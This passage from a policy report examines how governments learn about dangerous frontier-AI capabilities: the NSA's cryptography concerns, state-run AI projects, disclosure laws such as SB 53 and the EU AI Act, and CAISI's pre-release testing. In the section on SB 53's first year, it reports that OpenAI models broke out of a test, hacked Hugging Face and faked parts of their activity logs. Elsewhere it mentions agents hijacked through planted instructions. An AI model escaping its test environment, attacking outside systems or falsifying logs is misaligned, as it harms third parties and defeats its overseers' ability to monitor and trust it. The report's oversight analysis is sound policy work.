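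The agencies did not name the affected systems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, lost more than 20 percent of its value, according to Wheatley. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy and security expert Christopher Soghoian blamed the panic on the lack of solid information. He argued that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST, rather than the NSA, should speak for the government.

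In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not announce a pause, and they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

A day later, Reuters reported that all three companies had paused. Two unnamed sources said in its story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that Google's cryptography research had come almost to a standstill in November. One of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Constantin (2026), in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports*, notes that no one had previously reported the Google pause. But VandeHei,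 writing the same day as Reuters, said it was unclear whether all the companies had stopped. The accounts could all be true if the companies stopped searching for new attacks but kept testing what their models could do. None of the three has publicly confirmed a pause.

Reuters also reported that the NSA had shared proposed rules with AI companies. Under the proposal, people in the industry might need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery made with AI. Companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. It noted that the government often requires clearances for sensitive contract work but has rarely used them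 to restrict theoretical science.

### Whether to slow the research

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued for caution in disclosing discoveries but against slowing discovery itself. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, wrote that people trust modern cryptography because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it. Countries and companies cannot expect to keep mathematical discoveries to themselves, so a pause would leave adversaries free to find the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument with approval in their joint statement, which suggests they were not content with a pause.

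Officials have not published their reasons. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, while the companies are largely responsible for their own security. A working attack would expose current traffic until systems move to post-quantum methods. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will take longer. New encryption also can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to make the decisions about it.

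The disagreement depends largely on whether a rival is more likely to steal an attack or to discover it independently. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within a few months of each other, which favors Goldwasser's view. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. But if completing an attack takes enormous computing power, as the companies suggested, a rival with less of it would gain a lot from stealing their work. A short pause while the most important systems change over is easier to justify than an indefinite one.

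A pause could also leave the government knowing less. The companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release, and those tests led to the discoveries they reported. If the NSA's restrictions also cover the tests, the next discovery may come from a foreign laboratory. A company that expects to lose a line of research if it reports a discovery also has less reason to look for one or to report it quickly.

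The NSA may also not be the best recipient. It protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so learning of a weakness first would give it time to use that weakness before anyone fixed it. Soghoian, whom Wheatley quotes from Reuters, complains that outsiders can't tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the agency.

### Which laws could make an AI discovery secret

None of the existing secrecy laws fits the cryptography findings well. The executive order on classification lets officials classify their own analysis of what Anthropic and OpenAI told them. But the companies found the weaknesses through their own testing, not through work for the government, so the order probably doesn't cover their notes.

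If a model produced a new nuclear bomb design, the design would probably be Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act as soon as it was generated, and the company would be holding it. But the Act does not cover code-breaking, hacking or pathogens.

Export controls apply more widely. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends certain technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States, even if the company developed it with its own money. This requirement could seriously disrupt a research team with many foreign members. But the rules generally exempt published information, and they do not stop one American from sharing the technology with another.

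A clearance requirement could give the government control over private discoveries that these laws can't, partly because courts enforce the nondisclosure agreements that come with a clearance. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled against a former CIA officer who had published a book without the review he had agreed to, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. If a company's cryptographers had clearances and worked on a team that coordinated with the NSA, officials would also have a better argument that the team was producing its results for the government, which could then classify them. This may be part of the proposal's appeal, although Reuters did not report any legal basis for the proposal. One of Reuters's sources said that some foreign cryptographers could be barred from seeing their own work.

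A direct ban on publication would raise First Amendment problems. In the 1990s, the government required a license to post encryption source code online, and Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court could decide. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. A mathematical argument written in English should have at least as strong a claim to protection.

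A limit on what companies may use their models to calculate would be easier to defend than a limit on what their researchers may say, because the Supreme Court has never recognized a general right to carry out scientific experiments. Congress would probably still have to pass a law, since no existing statute clearly gives the NSA power over private mathematics.

A truly voluntary pause avoids most of these questions. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The NSA has some leverage over the AI companies because it also examines their unreleased models, and VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that felt coerced could sue the agency, but it also needs the agency's goodwill.

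### Moving frontier AI into a state-run project

Soghoian described the NSA's plan to Reuters as "nationalising AI-enabled encryption research". Others have proposed bringing all development of the most capable AI under the state. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would start such a project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that private companies could not protect superhuman AI from foreign spies and should not control it. In his account, the companies might continue to exist and join the project much as defense contractors do.

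A president could not take over the companies without authority from Congress. When Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he lacked that authority. Even if Congress passed a law allowing a takeover, the government would owe the owners compensation, and the companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers alone. A contract that gave the government control over particular models or research teams would be cheaper.

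A state-run project would give officials a clear right to information. They could decide which tests to run, see the results, and classify them under the existing order, because the work would belong to the government. Staff could use secret information about weapons and foreign hackers when designing the tests. But the project would have to discover what its models could do, and officials might not hear about it promptly, just as Groves did not know about Compton's reactor in Chicago and Truman did not know about the bomb. The project would also reveal nothing directly about foreign models or American companies outside it.

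The most serious objection is that a single project would concentrate power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that one project would probably be worse than several, mainly for this reason. Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Someone who controlled the only highly capable AI could need far fewer of them. Private development carries a similar risk if one company gets far ahead, and Aschenbrenner prefers the state because a company has no voters or legislature to answer to. The objection is weaker against a government project that leaves other developers in business, but such a project would also give the government less control.

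The project could lose many of its best researchers if it required security clearances. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked where leading AI researchers came from and worked, found that in 2022 slightly more of the top researchers at American institutions came from China than from the United States. Many of the researchers from China would struggle to get a clearance, and others might go to a foreign competitor. The Manhattan Project shows that a secret program can use foreign talent, since it relied on refugees such as Szilard, Teller and Wigner, but it also admitted Klaus Fuchs, a refugee who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

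The public would probably learn less, too. Frontier companies publish system cards and sell access to their models, so outside researchers can test them and catch some of what the companies miss. A government project could classify its test results and never release the models. Congress heard little about the Manhattan Project, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article more than thirty years later partly because citizens still knew too little about nuclear weapons to judge the policy. But a government AI project would be hard to hide from other countries. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would notice an American project on this scale and might try to sabotage it or race to match it.

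## Laws that make companies disclose dangerous capabilities

A disclosure law lets a company keep control of its research but requires it to tell officials what it is doing or has found. The Atomic Energy Act's 180-day rule for nuclear inventions is an old example. Since 2023 the US government, the European Union and several US states have created similar duties for AI companies, although the US federal requirement lasted less than fifteen months.

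How much officials learn from a disclosure law depends on which companies and events trigger a report, what the report must contain, who receives it and how soon, who else may see it, what the penalty is for not reporting, and who checks that the report is true. A large fine has little effect if the trigger is so narrow that companies never have to report anything.

### The federal duty of 2023

President Joe Biden created the federal duty to disclose in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense and demand information from companies. Companies training or planning to train a sufficiently large model had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model had done in safety tests. Owners of very large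 computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

The order measured a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The limit was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data such as genetic sequences. Nobody can measure a model's dangerous capabilities before it exists, but a company knows roughly how many operations it will use because it has to reserve the computers in advance. Most later laws use the same kind of limit for this reason. However, the number of operations is only a rough guide to ability, and a developer with a more efficient training method can build an equally dangerous model below the limit.

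The Commerce Department began demanding information in early 2024 and in September proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. The Defense Production Act protected companies' confidential information and made willful refusal a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Companies had to report even models they had not yet built. They also had to report the results of safety tests, but the order did not require them to run any. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished the rule, so there is little public evidence of how well it worked.

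### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law follows an approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues 2025) that supporters call "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims.

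California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training of the same model. Its heavier duties apply only to large developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it looks for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

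A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report, which can be part of the system card, must summarize the developer's risk assessments and their results. A three-week delay like Google DeepMind's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law if the model were above the limit. But companies decide what counts as an adequate assessment, and the bill sets no particular standards for what they disclose, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

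For unreleased models, a large developer's main duty is to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summary does not have to include test results.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", including those with unreleased models, within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Companies and members of the public can file incident reports through a portal that Cal OES runs and describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

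The state exempts these reports from public records requests. Only staff with "a specific need to know" may see the internal-use summaries, a rule similar to the one for classified documents. Officials may share incident reports with the federal government, but the law does not expressly let them share the summaries. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, provided they explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

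The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company in this class. Smaller developers of frontier models must also publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but the section on fines does not mention these smaller developers.

### New York and the European Union

New York lawmakers first passed a tougher version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have allowed fines of $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amended act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for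 later ones, according to the governor's office. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The biggest differences are in reporting deadlines and supervision. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York also puts a new office in its Department of Financial Services in charge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's powers to make and enforce rules as broad. If the office finds the definition of an incident unclear or the reports lacking in detail, it may be able to fix this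 without waiting for the legislature.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 American order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission may learn about a model while it is still in training, well before release. Developers must also evaluate these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Unlike the American order, the Act requires developers to run tests as well as report the results.

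In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that details how companies can comply with the Act. A company that signs it agrees to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each new model, normally by the time of release. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

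Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The weak point is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that never plans to sell a model in Europe, and uses it only to speed up its own research, can argue that it has no obligations to the Commission.

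| | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training, or planning to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Release, internal use or an incident involving a model above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Essentially the same as California | A general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations, or one the Commission designates |
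| What companies report | Training plans, protection of weights, safety test results | Framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries, incidents | Essentially the same as California | The model's existence, framework, safety report, serious incidents |
| To whom, and how fast | Commerce Department; quarterly under the proposed rule | The public by release; the state every three months on internal use and within 15 days of discovering an incident | The public by release; the state within 72 hours for incidents | The Commission; two weeks for a new model, 2 to 15 days for incidents under the code |
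| Confidentiality | Officials had to protect business information | Reports to the state exempt from records requests; companies may redact published documents | Companies may redact published documents | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 or a year in prison | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| Who checks | Commerce could ask further questions | No routine check; the attorney general can sue | A new state office and the attorney general | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
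| Unreleased models | Covered from the planning stage | Internal-use summaries and incidents | Internal-use summaries and incidents | Notification, unless the research exemption applies |

### What happened in SB 53's first year

The first public accusation came within weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken the law with its release of the GPT-5.3-Codex model. According to Fortune (2026), if a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against it deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that risk level but that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

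The case shows that the law lets the state fine a company for ignoring its own published framework, which before 2026 risked only embarrassment. But outsiders could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's risk level. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the state would have to depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law set up no regular way to verify compliance.

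A more serious case came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models, including an unreleased one, had broken out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 10 an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition's four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to catastrophe. Even the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone is hurt as a result. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out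 such behavior and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought the hack might meet the first two of these conditions. The test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. In July, it was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew if they had tried to hide what they were doing. Outside investigators reported in late August, after the hearing, that the models had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue. The last condition is still hard to show, because the hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Companies also have to decide whether an incident meets the conditions before they report it, and officials usually can't assess that for themselves without the report.

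The European code would fit the case better because it requires companies to report breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days, even if no one is injured. But the research exemption could still exempt an internal test from the Act.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was no secret that none of the companies had met the incident thresholds when the law passed. The state's annual reports on incidents, due from January 1, 2027, will give the public its first official figures, but only as anonymous totals.

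*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November, treats California's SB 53 mainly as a way of producing evidence for later policy. It explains that regulating too early could lock in bad rules, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The study calls the law "a critical first step" but concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and has to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It says the state still has to work out questions such as how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports.

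By that standard, the first year was disappointing. The law led companies to publish frameworks that outsiders could hold them to. But the most important evidence about dangerous capabilities came from Hugging Face, OpenAI's voluntary disclosure, and investigators given access on OpenAI's terms. State officials may have learned more from the confidential summaries, but nobody outside the state government can tell.

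OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. California also passed two laws on audits. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, one sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and the other requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires any company to undergo an audit. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by November 16, whether to require independent checks and expand incident reporting.

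### How chemical plants are declared and inspected

Governments have long required chemical companies to disclose dangerous capabilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers many chemicals that have ordinary industrial uses. Thiodiglycol is an ingredient in some inks, but it can also be turned into mustard gas in one step. A plant that makes, processes or consumes more than a tonne of it in a year must declare this to its government, which reports it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Plants must also declare if they produce more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War and now used to make plastics. American plants send their declarations to the same Commerce Department bureau that handled reporting under Executive Order 14110.

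The OPCW then sends inspectors to some of the plants. At larger plants that handle thiodiglycol, the inspectors give 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours. They compare the company's records with its equipment and chemicals, and may take samples. The company can keep inspectors from seeing trade secrets unrelated to the treaty if it answers their questions another way. If an American company refuses to let them in, officials need a warrant. The main American chemical trade association helped test these procedures before the treaty was finished and then lobbied the Senate to ratify it, partly because its members stood to lose foreign customers if the United States stayed out.

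No American AI law in force provides for anything like these inspections. Such inspections would work well for some of what AI companies report. Training a large model takes a lot of chips and electricity, so an inspector could check a company's declared training runs against its records and data centers, much as the OPCW checks declared quantities of chemicals. A declaration of dangerous capabilities would be harder to check. An inspector who finds phosgene already knows what it does, but would have to test a model to learn what it can do, and the tests may miss capabilities that better elicitation would have revealed.

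The convention also shows how much inspectors depend on honest declarations. After Syria joined in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons program, OPCW experts spent years trying to resolve gaps in its declaration. Any member country can demand a surprise inspection of a site in another, but none ever has.

### When silence gives a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, companies will disclose even bad news voluntarily, because staying silent makes them look worse. Where those conditions hold, governments may not need to force companies to disclose.

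Suppose three companies have models with hazard levels of 2, 5 and 8, where higher is more dangerous. The regulator knows the three levels but not which company has which, and it restricts each company according to how dangerous its model seems. If all three stay silent, the regulator judges each of them at the average, 5. The company at 2 then seems more dangerous than it is, so it publishes its results. The regulator now knows that the silent companies are at 5 and 8, and judges both at their average, 6.5. The company at 5 now seems more dangerous than it is, so it publishes too. The regulator then knows that the remaining company is at 8 without seeing its results.

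This process depends on conditions that often don't hold in AI. One is that disclosure doesn't harm the company. Suppose publishing test results reveals trade secrets, and the loss is as bad for a company as two extra points of hazard. The company at 2 will still publish, because it gains three points. But the company at 5 would gain only 1.5, so it stays silent, and the regulator can't distinguish it from the company at 8. If the loss were equivalent to four points, none of the three would publish.

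The regulator also has to be able to check the reports. If it can't, a company with very dangerous capabilities can claim that they are much less dangerous, and the regulator is back to judging every company as if it posed the average danger. A fine for false statements, such as the one in SB 53, helps only if someone is likely to discover that a statement is false.

A regulator can't infer anything from a company's silence about a model the regulator doesn't know exists. If Anthropic released a model without a system card, officials could draw conclusions from the omission, but they can't if a company trains a model and uses it only internally. A duty to register models during training, as in Executive Order 14110 and to some extent the EU's AI Act, informs regulators that such models exist.

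The hardest case is a company that does not know its own hazard level because it has not tested for it. Suppose each company, whatever its level, has a 50 percent chance of having tested its model, and the regulator can't tell which have. Companies that tested and found a 2 or a 5 will still publish, but one that found an 8 can stay silent and look like a company that never tested. The regulator then judges every silent company to be at 5.75, which is much better for the company that found an 8 than being judged at its true level.

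Requiring companies to report every test result can make things worse by discouraging testing. If a company tests, the regulator will judge it at 2, 5 or 8, which averages 5. If it doesn't test, it has nothing to report, and a regulator that takes its silence to mean it has no results will also judge it at 5. Testing costs money, so a company that cares only about how it looks to the regulator will skip it. Under voluntary disclosure, the same company would have had a reason to test, because it could publish a good result and withhold a bad one.

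SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, but sets no minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that a rule like this rewards a company for doing weaker assessments or none. The law limits this problem by requiring each company to follow a framework that covers internal use, but the company writes that framework itself. The EU's approach is stronger because it makes the testing itself compulsory.

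Evidence from other markets also suggests that silence reveals less than the theory predicts. The economist Alan Mathios studied American salad dressings before and after nutrition labels became compulsory in the 1990s. Beforehand, all the low-fat dressings had labels, as the theory predicts, but most of the fattiest ones did not. These lost sales once they had to carry labels, so some shoppers apparently had not taken a missing label as a warning. In laboratory games, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people are too trusting when someone withholds information from them. A specialist regulator should do better than a shopper, but only if it has enough staff to notice what is missing.

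AI companies want to look capable as well as safe, because capable models attract customers and investors. This helps explain why they voluntarily publish impressive hacking scores. They have less reason to publish their own security failures or evidence that a model is hard to control.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to receive reports, license outside reviewers and write rules.

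Several provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deal with the problems in SB 53. The bill defines a critical safety incident to include unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack. Companies would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. Large developers would also have to send summaries of the risks of using their models internally every three months, and could change that schedule only if the under secretary agreed.

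Companies could still redact what they publish, but would have to give the under secretary the full version of their own reports. They could also delay publishing a report on a model they release confidentially for security reasons, as long as the under secretary receives the report by the time of the release. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview might have qualified for this delay. If so, the government would have received a full written report by the time the first partners got the model.

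The bill has three levels of duties. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to register with the department, disclose its main owners, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows its own framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed verification organization. This organization would judge whether the framework is good enough, including for internal use, and report to the government at least every six months. It would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, so a very large company could not avoid scrutiny by failing to test.

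Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. A company that withheld a report for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could also restrict or suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

One weakness of the bill is that the under secretary could raise the limit of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. The bill requires the under secretary to consider improvements in training efficiency when setting the limit, but those improvements are a reason to lower it, and Congress would have to pass another law to do so.

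The bill would also stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk reporting and audit requirements on companies, including those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Supporters want to avoid what the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte calls "a patchwork of state regulations". This is a good exchange if the federal office works, since the federal requirements are mostly stricter. If a later president neglected the office, state attorneys general who had opted in could still receive incident reports and sue, but states could not pass stronger laws.

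Other proposals would go further. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit the largest models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). These disclosures would help officials track the unreleased models that companies use for their own research.

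### Cost, leaks and regulatory capture

Companies complain that reporting takes skilled people away from other work, including safety work, and that overlapping laws multiply the effort. This objection is weak for the present duties, which mostly require the largest companies to summarize work they already do. It would be stronger if laws required frequent outside assessments. Arnold and Llerena suggest regular reports rather than a rush before each release, and a short notice right after an incident, with details to follow once the company has dealt with it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that usually favors light regulation, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

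Leaks are a more serious concern, because a government office that collects descriptions of dangerous capabilities and of how companies protect their weights becomes a target for spies. The FRONTIER Act would let companies require auditors to read sensitive material on site, without taking notes or making copies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has handled chemical companies' secrets under similar restrictions for almost thirty years. But restricting access too tightly can make a report useless. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that limit who may see internal-use assessments, because a state agency that learns of a national security risk can do little about it unless it can tell federal officials.

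Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. When OpenAI asks for stricter regulation, smaller rivals have reason to suspect that it wants rules whose costs only a large company can afford. The high revenue and spending thresholds address much of this concern by exempting start-ups, but a mid-sized company just large enough to be covered still faces the costs.

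Capture through expertise is harder to prevent. Few people understand frontier models well enough to check them, and the companies can pay more than governments or think tanks. By the time the Carnegie study came out, one of its writers had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and another writer and an adviser had joined Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively. Verification organizations would also have a conflict of interest because the companies they judge would pay them, as banks paid the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could revoke the license of an organization that lost its independence, and GAO would report on the problem every year. An auditor that wants to be rehired may still go easy on a client, so the department would need some ability to test models itself.

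## How the US government tests models before release

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, is small and depends on companies agreeing to give it access to their models. In June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA a second, more secret role, deciding which models are so good at hacking that the government should see them before anyone else outside the company. Testing lets officials gather their own evidence about a model, but they still need the company to provide it.

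### A CAISI evaluation step by step

An evaluation starts with an agreement between CAISI and the company. CAISI signed its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Each company agreed to provide its major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements had no provision for publishing test results and did not cover the other frontier companies.

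Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the description of the new agreements from its website and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

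The developer then hands over the model, frequently with its safeguards reduced or removed so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Developers don't always do this, so CAISI has probably had to judge some models only with their safeguards on. The ordinary version is still useful for testing how hard it is for a customer to get past the safeguards.

The tests can be simple. CAISI's staff and UK AISI examined OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024. CAISI's staff gave it 40 public hacking challenges, and it solved 18, while the best older model tested for comparison solved 14. The testers had limited time, so the score is best read as a minimum. The 18 included three cryptography challenges that none of the older models had solved. Less than two years later, the cryptographic abilities of unreleased models alarmed the NSA.

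CAISI lacks the expertise to judge every danger, so it brings in other agencies through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, including the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They help CAISI design tests and red-team systems, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. The subjects of this work include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

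The company agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A nuclear weapons specialist can't type a question that contains Restricted Data into a model on a company's ordinary servers, and the correct answer may be secret too. On a secure system, the specialist can ask the question and grade the answer, but company staff without clearances may see only part of the result.

Finally, the testers tell the developer what they found. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's researchers found a way for an attacker to take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. But as Transformer points out, neither companies nor other federal agencies have any legal duty to listen to CAISI.

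### CAISI's record and its budget

According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and some of these were of leading models that were still unreleased. This is the best public evidence that American officials see some models the public does not know about. In its announcement, NIST did not separate the tests run before a release from those run afterward, or mention any case in which a test led a company to delay or change a model.

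CAISI also tests foreign models that anyone can download, which it can do without an agreement with the developer. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. It published another DeepSeek evaluation on May 1, 2026.

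CAISI had about $15 million for 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, Transformer reports. In 2025, the Department of Defense awarded leading AI companies contracts worth $200 million each, more than ten times CAISI's budget. Even so, CAISI has attracted some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, or making models pursue the goals their developers intend.

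A bill before the House Science Committee, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Its supporters had wanted more, but a House rule kept them from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do much the same work "a little bit better". A permanent legal basis may matter more than the extra money, because a new commerce secretary could now give CAISI's work to someone else.

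### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

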